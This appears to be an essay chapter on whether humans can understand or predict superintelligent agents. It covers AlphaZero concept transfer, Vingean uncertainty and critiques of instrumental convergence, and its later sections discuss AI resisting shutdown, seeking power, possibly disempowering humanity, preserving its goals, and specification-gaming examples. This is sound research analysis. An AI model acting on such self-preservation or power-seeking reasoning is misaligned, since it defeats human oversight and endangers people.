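As Deutsch suggests, people could also use machines to extend their memory and speed. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, and for some years such teams beat both unaided people and unaided programs. The programs have since improved so much that a human partner usually adds little. Hutter expects the same of a brain with electronic extensions, because the artificial part could grow without limit but the biological part could not. Eventually the person would hardly contribute to the thinking. In the interview with Kelly, Vinge compared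 such growth to diluting a thimble of indigo dye in a bathtub, then a swimming pool and finally the Atlantic. The enlarged mind might understand everything that its new companions did, but it is doubtful whether that would count as a person understanding them.

### Watching a faster society from outside

Hutter asks what people could learn about a society of software minds by observing it from outside. He first imagines that a fixed amount of matter is turning into better and better computers, so that the society speeds up without spreading. For a while, the outsiders could record what happened and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. If the society ran a thousand times faster than they did, a single day's recording would take them almost three years to watch, and at a million times faster, about 2,700 years. Eventually their equipment would be too slow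 to record what happened.

People can learn about a society without watching every minute of it. Historians have evidence about only a tiny fraction of the days of ancient Rome, but they still know a good deal about how Romans lived. Outsiders could likewise learn by sampling a few seconds at a time, as long as they could make sense of what they saw.

Hutter doubts that people could understand such minds, because an efficient society would compress its information, and fully compressed information looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. Compression removes regularities. For example, a short instruction can replace a file that consists of the letters "ab" repeated a million times. A file that is as short as possible has no regularities left, because any that remained would make further compression possible.

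Outsiders could also never be sure that what looked like noise was meaningless. The digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program can produce them. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for every string of digits.

Hutter's argument applies better to stored data than to a whole society. Messages need some redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors, and machines that mine ore or build computers behave in regular ways. Encryption already makes most internet traffic look like noise, but an eavesdropper can still tell how much data is moving, when, and often between which computers.

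Hutter accepts that outsiders could still measure coarse statistical and thermodynamic properties. They could weigh the computers or measure their power supply and heat output. Landauer's limit implies that a sealed computer giving off a gigawatt of heat at room temperature could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. But the outsiders couldn't tell from the heat whether the computer was thinking or was just an electric heater. Hutter suspects that they would eventually stop associating what they saw with intelligence and would study it as an interesting physical process, much like a black hole seen from a safe distance.

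Astronomers have already looked for other civilisations in this way. In 2015 a team searched observations of about 100,000 galaxies for the infrared glow that a civilisation would produce if it used most of a galaxy's starlight. They found no galaxy that obviously gave off more than 85 percent of its starlight as waste heat. They needed to assume only that any civilisation must get rid of its heat, and nothing about how its members thought.

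The minds inside could also choose to slow down and explain themselves. Hutter points out that they could feed people information no faster than a human brain could absorb it, which for a reader means those 18 gigabytes in a lifetime. If people were already close to a ceiling on intelligence, which he doubts, the minds inside would differ from them mainly in speed and in how much information they had. People could then follow a slow-motion recording for as long as people were able to make one.

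The outsiders would be in a much worse position if the society expanded by turning matter into computers. Hutter expects them to compete with it for resources and be worse at it. They might flee, but the expansion could eventually approach the speed of light. They would see plenty of evidence of what the society was doing but might not have long to study it.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

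Chess programs already far surpass people, so researchers can test whether people can learn from them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the internal activity of its neural network. People and AlphaZero presumably arrived at some of the same ideas because both had to win the same game. But a search for human concepts won't reveal the ones that people lack.

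Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones. They then searched for a direction that used as few of the internal numbers as possible and along which positions in the chosen continuation scored higher at every step than those in the worse ones.

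They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions of that kind. They kept only the concepts that this student could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. The rejected concepts included familiar ideas and ones that applied to only a single position, so this does not mean that people could never learn 98 percent of what AlphaZero knows.

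Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
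| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move from the opponent, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move had weakened the defences around the black king, though the detour seemed to have gained nothing. As a result, a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game now worked in one continuation. White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades nine points' worth of pieces for six.

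Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they learned to look for strange moves in general. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues admit that the idea shared by two of their example puzzles isn't obvious, and that their own descriptions may not fully capture it. So the players learned to use something nobody could fully put into words, though people often learn skills from one another this way too.

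Some of AlphaZero's advantage can't be taught. AlphaZero can examine about 60,000 positions a second, which no grandmaster could learn to do. The project's earlier paper, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), names three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. It deals only with the last two.

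### Checking what nobody could have found

People can sometimes confirm that an answer is right even if they could never have found it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed an audience that 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287 equals 2⁶⁷ − 1. He reportedly said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who knows long multiplication can check the result in a few minutes.

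Proof checkers make this possible for much longer arguments. Lean, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. A mathematician can rely on one of these proofs without trusting the model or following its reasoning, as long as they trust Lean and check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

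People can even confirm that someone else sees a difference they can't see themselves. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If she sees no difference, she can only guess, and her chance of being right forty times in a row is about one in a trillion. If she is right every time, he can be practically certain that there is a difference, though he still doesn't know what red looks like. A similar test might show people that a superintelligence could grasp a distinction that they couldn't.

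In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a modest computer can check much harder claims in a similar way, by asking a far more powerful computer a series of partly random questions. For example, it could find out which side wins from a given position on an enormous chessboard, if the rules limit the length of the game. If the powerful computer gave a false answer, it would almost certainly contradict itself.

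These methods work for claims with exact definitions. But a superintelligence might claim that a new form of government would make people happier for the next two centuries. Lean couldn't check that, and nobody could repeat the experiment forty times. People would have to judge the claim by the reasons given for it, which they might not be able to follow, or by how reliable the machine had been on questions they could check.

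### How far the chess evidence reaches

The best chess programs are rated perhaps 800 points above the world champion, though the comparison is rough because people and programs seldom play rated games against each other. That gap would make the programs about a hundred times as strong, measured by the odds of winning. A trillion-fold lead would be 4,800 points, so the grandmasters in the experiment were learning from a program with only about a sixth of that lead.

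The size of the gap may matter less than this suggests. A chess novice rated 800 is about 2,000 points below the world champion, which makes the champion a hundred thousand times as strong, yet the novice can still follow much of what the champion says about a game. This supports Hanson's view that someone who can think abstractly can learn from a much more capable mind. But a novice and a champion have the same kind of brain and speak the same language, and the champion remembers being a beginner.

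In chess, the grandmasters also always knew that AlphaZero was trying to win. Finding out what another mind wants is one of the hardest parts of understanding it, and someone watching a superintelligence might have to infer its goal from its actions. If they got the goal wrong, they might misread every action.

Schut and colleagues could also look inside AlphaZero's network and run it as often as they liked, and AlphaZero was not trained to help or mislead them. A superintelligence might not allow that access. But if it wanted people to understand it, it could explain itself in words and answer their questions, whereas the grandmasters had only a list of moves to learn from.

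## What can be predicted about agents much smarter than the predictor?

Anyone who could always predict a chess engine's next move could play as well as the engine by making that move themselves. The same reasoning seems to show that people can't predict a superintelligence, because a person who could foresee its every choice could make the same choices and would then be a superintelligence too. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives this argument for the "event horizon thesis", a version of the unpredictability thesis.

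The argument shows that people can't predict every choice a much smarter agent makes. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that the predictor has no machine to help, since anyone can learn a chess engine's next move by running a second copy of it. But predicting some of an agent's choices, or their results, takes much less ability. An amateur can often guess that an engine will recapture after losing a piece, and can predict before the first move that the engine will win.

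### Surer of the result, less sure of the moves

Arbital, a reference work on AI that Yudkowsky helped to write, defines *Vingean uncertainty* as the state of someone thinking about a sufficiently intelligent program, who becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions but more confident of their final outcome. *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will arrive. The passenger would make the same prediction if the friend lived elsewhere and every turn were different.

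A thought experiment in the Arbital entry shows that expectations about an opponent's moves don't determine expectations about who will win. Suppose someone is playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, and assigns a probability to each of its legal moves, such as 5 percent each if there are twenty. A hypothetical machine called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move they thought unlikely, they should conclude that it is probably a blunder, whereas an unlikely move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something good that they overlooked.

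Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires knowing its goal, the domain it acts in, and how competent it is. All three are harder to know for a superintelligence. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and its record of games was evidence of its competence. An observer could try to infer an unknown agent's goal from the results of its past actions, but different goals can fit the same results. The observer would also have no record of how well the agent did at things it had never tried.

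The domain may be the hardest to know. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. No set of rules lists everything a superintelligence could do in the real world. In very simple domains, though, even the exact moves can be predictable. People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so no opponent can surprise them with anything better. As Ord's lone king shows, competence doesn't guarantee success if the position has no winning moves.

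A chess player facing an opponent a thousand times as strong, measured by the odds of winning, can already be 99.9 percent sure of losing. A trillion-fold gap raises that certainty by less than 0.1 percentage points. A larger gap doesn't reduce uncertainty about an agent's goal in the same way. Someone who is only 90 percent sure what an agent wants can't be much more than 90 percent sure what it will bring about, unless agents with other goals would bring it about too.

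### Means that suit many ends

Some things might be useful for almost any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable AI would try to survive, protect its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi can't do so if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and it could calculate faster with more computers. Bostrom made a similar list in 2012, adding better technology, and called the idea instrumental convergence. He combined it with the "orthogonality thesis", that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both ideas are true, people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing what it wanted.

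In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that the agent will try to get them. Bostrom conflates the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A prediction that AI will disempower humanity needs the further premise that the AI will seek that much power despite the time, risk and harm to others involved.

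Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for convergence requires an account of what it means for something to be "useful", or to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the account needs a baseline for comparison. For example, a badly paid job makes buying a house more likely than having no job does, but less likely than a well-paid job does.

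### Counting the agents that would stay switched on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace such informal arguments with theorems. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as the average reward the agent could go on to earn from it by acting perfectly:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

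V(s) is the total reward from the best possible course of action starting at s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over all the rewards that the states might carry, used so that the result depends as little as possible on assumptions about what the agent wants.

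Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures reachable from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. They defined "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many shuffles favour each state. They also proved that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more futures open tend to be best.

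Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is best three times in four. If staying on instead offers 999 outcomes, it is best 999 times in a thousand. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

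Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reject that conclusion because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, but then the number of states no longer matters, and representing shutdown as one state doesn't make it unattractive.

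This is a serious problem for the counting argument. Giving equal probabilities to all outcomes after the Singularity has a similar problem, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A count of shuffles is relevant only if training could easily have produced the shuffled values instead, and developers don't choose an agent's values at random.

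### What random desires would favour

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence attaches a random value to every possible way the world could turn out, then works out which choices its desires would make rational. He finds that it is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But with three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to prefer the one that leaves least to chance. In one of his examples, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

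He also finds a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day for 26 days and can take one or wait. The first prize is its favourite only one time in 26, so it will probably wait. A third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can choose between two prizes if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly take the first prize if it changes them. There are then three possible results: the first prize with its present desires, the second prize with its present desires, and the first prize with changed desires. If the three are equally likely to be its favourite, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

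These biases are weaker than the tendencies Bostrom lists. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and the bias towards keeping options open can even work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leaves more possible choices ahead. Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

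Desires are random in Gallow's model in the sense that how much an agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values any other, even one that is almost identical. An agent might therefore love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Most goals that people would recognise as goals give similar outcomes similar values, as when an agent simply wants more of something, and resources are useful for a wide range of such goals. So although Gallow's results show that convergence doesn't follow from rationality alone, it could still hold for the kinds of goals that machines are likely to have.

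### When power would be worth having

Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first position widens the range in every direction, almost every agent will choose it.

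Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent will choose. His proof works with three or more outcomes. With ten outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, while another might let it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25 percent. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will prefer the first position. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome will prefer the second, because the first would give it only an 11 percent chance. People therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

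This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful whatever the agent wants. Even then, the agent might not pursue that power if it expected to do very well without it, or if pursuing it meant giving up a lot. Seeking power is riskier when many agents keep each other in check, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may not help much in predicting their behaviour.

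The size of the gap therefore matters most if one agent pulls ahead of all others. If its lead grows from a thousand-fold to a trillion-fold, its attempts to gain power become more likely to succeed, and so more rational. Gallow warns against assuming that the downsides of such attempts shrink as intelligence rises, since what counts as a downside depends on what the agent wants, which we don't know. But he also lists the probability of failure among the things a rational agent considers, and greater ability should reduce that probability whatever the agent wants. Once failure is very unlikely, though, a larger lead makes little difference.

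Bostrom suggested that an agent calculating pi might eliminate people because they could be a threat and because they are made of useful matter. People would become less of a threat as the gap in intelligence grows, so the first reason should weaken. Their bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so the agent would have little reason to want their atoms in particular. It might still want the land and sunlight they depend on, and a wider gap wouldn't weaken that reason.

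### What competition would make predictable

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom suggested that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, if copper is cheaper in one city than in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the price difference roughly equals the cost of moving it. We can predict this without knowing what they will spend the profit on. More capable traders would probably notice smaller differences and remove them sooner, so the prediction should become more accurate as traders improve. But it applies only where separate owners trade, and superintelligences might find some other way to share out resources.

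A more general argument is that competition eliminates inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A rival could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left. Yudkowsky has argued that agents open to such sure losses won't survive enough optimisation, so the rest will behave as if they maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney assumes this kind of agent in his proofs but is sceptical of the argument. An agent could avoid the loss by refusing the swap that completes the circle, or it might never meet a rival who offered the swaps. Even if the argument succeeds, we learn that an agent's choices are consistent, but not what it is trying to achieve.

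Natural selection is more informative about goals, since agents that make more copies of themselves become more common. This would happen sooner among machines that copied themselves quickly. Suppose one agent in a million belongs to a type that leaves 1 percent more copies in each generation than the others do. That type would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which would take about 28,000 years if a generation lasted twenty years and about two months if it lasted an hour.

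But selection needs variation, and software can copy itself almost perfectly. Agents that foresaw where unrestricted copying would lead might also agree to limit it. Whether they could enforce the limit, and whether the prediction holds at all, depends on how evenly matched they were. The gap between machines and people matters little here, because machines that are all a trillion times as capable as people can compete with each other just as fiercely as machines that are all a thousand times as capable.

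### Spreading into space

Bostrom's most specific prediction in 1998 was that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had set out the premises. An advanced civilisation could build probes that copy themselves using material they find. Expansion would then take few of the civilisation's own resources, since it would have to build only the first few probes. Bostrom gave a tenth of the speed of light as an example of their speed. His last premise was that there was a significant probability that the civilisation would choose to expand. If every probe made one copy at each stop, about 38 doublings would be enough to supply one for each of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.

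In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg extended the calculation to other galaxies in *Eternity in six hours*. They imagined a civilisation that takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, then uses the energy to launch self-copying probes directly at every galaxy it can reach. The probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or about 4.1 billion at 99 percent of it, before the expansion of the universe carried the rest away. Once the collectors were in place, the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output.

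The calculation suggests that a civilisation wouldn't need extraordinary intelligence or a very long time to begin spreading between galaxies, but it doesn't show that the civilisation would want to. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Seizing resources would only slow it down. An agent that wants as many of something as possible has a much better reason to expand, and so does one that wants to protect what it has from distant rivals. In a civilisation with many agents, a few that wanted to expand would be enough to start the spread, unless the others stopped them.

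The lack of any clear sign of alien civilisations is some evidence against the prediction. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years, roughly a ten-thousandth of its age. Bostrom assumed that people would notice if such probes reached the Earth, and none seem to have done so. The search for waste heat from other galaxies found no obvious sign of expansion there either. Advanced civilisations may usually stay at home, or there may be hardly any others, in which case the lack of signs is not evidence about what ours would do. Bostrom thought that almost all planets must fail at some unlikely step towards producing a civilisation that spreads, but he did not know which one.

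This prediction is about the same for agents a thousand or a trillion times as capable as people. A probe moving at 99 percent of the speed of light can go at most about 1 percent faster. More capable agents might build the collectors sooner or lose fewer probes on the way, but they would still need a reason to leave.

### Bostrom's tracks

All these predictions would be more precise if the predictor knew what the agent wanted. In *Attractors and Values*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) suggested that as technology and intelligence improve, agents become better at making the world match their desires. They also become able to change those desires to suit their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For instance, a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes could remove the craving. If powerful agents share only a few of the highest-order desires, Bostrom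 reasoned, civilisation could end up in only a few states.

He called the end states "attractors" and the routes towards them "tracks", because a civilisation on one would be unlikely to leave it without a major outside event. As an example, he imagined that every civilisation like ours produces one of two extremely persuasive religions. Whichever appears takes over the Earth and then turns as much of the universe as it can into whatever it holds sacred. Someone who knew about both religions could predict the two possible outcomes, but not the battles or conversions that would lead to them.

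Bostrom then listed six possible end states, which he said he had picked "out of the hat":

- as much pleasure as possible
- whatever people today, on average, want to want
- as much consciousness, or as many deep or religious experiences, as possible
- as much reproduction as possible
- as much of something practical, such as safety or computing power, as possible
- annihilation, which could also happen without anybody wanting it

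In the 1998 comments he applied this "track hypothesis" to the Singularity. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence and, unless they make a serious mistake, will give it values they approve of. Predicting the later world would therefore require working out which values the most influential people will hold at that time. Bostrom had written the year before that the most relevant considerations might be the limits of physics and the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when it becomes possible to choose one's desires.

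This prediction should get much stronger as the gap in intelligence grows. We can infer a lot about what a farmer wants from the temperature of a good greenhouse, but almost nothing from the temperature of a field, which depends on the weather. Accidents and opponents might still disrupt the plans of an agent with a thousand-fold advantage. With a trillion-fold advantage, the agent's goals and the laws of physics might explain most of what happened within its reach.

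The forecast would still be abstract. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might not know what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what that pleasure would feel like. The forecast also depends on a short list of values, a single dominant agent and unchanging goals.

### Values that people can't list

Bostrom kept the list short by leaving out activities that people value only as a means to something else. He argued that people play golf because it is fun, so they would give it up if stimulating their brains were more fun. Many golfers would disagree. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that people would refuse to spend their lives in it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. If people value thousands of activities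 for their own sake, there could be thousands of tracks.

A superintelligence might also have values that nobody chose. Thorstad describes several simple AI systems that learned the wrong goal. One, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. He doubts that far more capable systems would make such crude mistakes. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would act.

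Small differences in values also matter more as an agent becomes more powerful. Suppose one agent wants the greatest total happiness and another wants the highest average. As long as neither can change how many people there are, they will make the same choices, and an observer can't tell them apart. If they become able to create trillions of people, the first might fill the galaxy with moderately happy lives, while the second might prefer a small and very happy population. An agent's behavior when it was weaker may therefore not reveal its values precisely enough to predict the end state it would bring about with much more power.

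### Several agents on several tracks

If several agents share control, they could divide the available resources, and the future might not match any one agent's goal. Dividing the resources among Bostrom's six end states in tenths gives 3,003 possible divisions, without allowing for trades or wars. The forecast would cover a much wider range of futures than the original six, but it would still be of some use because some divisions would be similar.

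The agents might also want compatible things. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each happy with any toppings another suggests. Each can get any pizza they want, so one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

Bostrom wondered whether evolution would favour maximum reproduction if several value systems competed, since agents that spent their resources on anything else would fall behind. If so, a forecaster would not need to know what the first agents wanted, because few of their goals would survive. But the agents might foresee this outcome and prevent it, which is also a weakness of other predictions based on selection.

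### Values that change

The track hypothesis also assumes that a superintelligence will keep its goals. Bostrom described a machine that fully understands and controls its own workings, and whose makers reward it with pleasure for solving physics problems. If its final goal is pleasure, it will switch the pleasure on directly and abandon physics. An agent whose final goal is to solve the problems has no reason to do this, because feeling successful wouldn't solve them. Bostrom concluded that only goals about the outside world could keep such a machine working. The prediction applies to anything that can fully rewire itself, so it is about as strong for a trillion-fold gap in intelligence as for a thousand-fold one.

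It is less certain that an agent would protect a goal about the outside world from being changed. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he gives a case where it fails. An agent that wants a certain button pressed as often as possible should change its goal if the change will lead it to press that button more. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. They say it requires an agent to take the means to its current goals, which no longer include a goal it has dropped. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist, for example, isn't irrational to stop practising. Bostrom's defenders can reply that an agent still has its old goal while deciding whether to change it, and that the change would usually make the old goal harder to achieve.

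Even an agent determined to keep its goals might fail to do so when it designs a more capable successor. According to Arbital, it must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. It can't predict all of the successor's actions for the same reason that people can't predict all of its own. Suppose that each doubling of ability requires one redesign, and each redesign has a 1 percent chance of altering the goals. The original goals would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving the ten doublings in a thousand-fold increase, and about a 67 percent chance of surviving the forty doublings in a trillion-fold increase. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and agents might get better at checking their successors as they became more capable. But each successor would also be harder to check than the last, and nobody yet knows whether the agents' ability to check would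 grow faster than the difficulty of checking.
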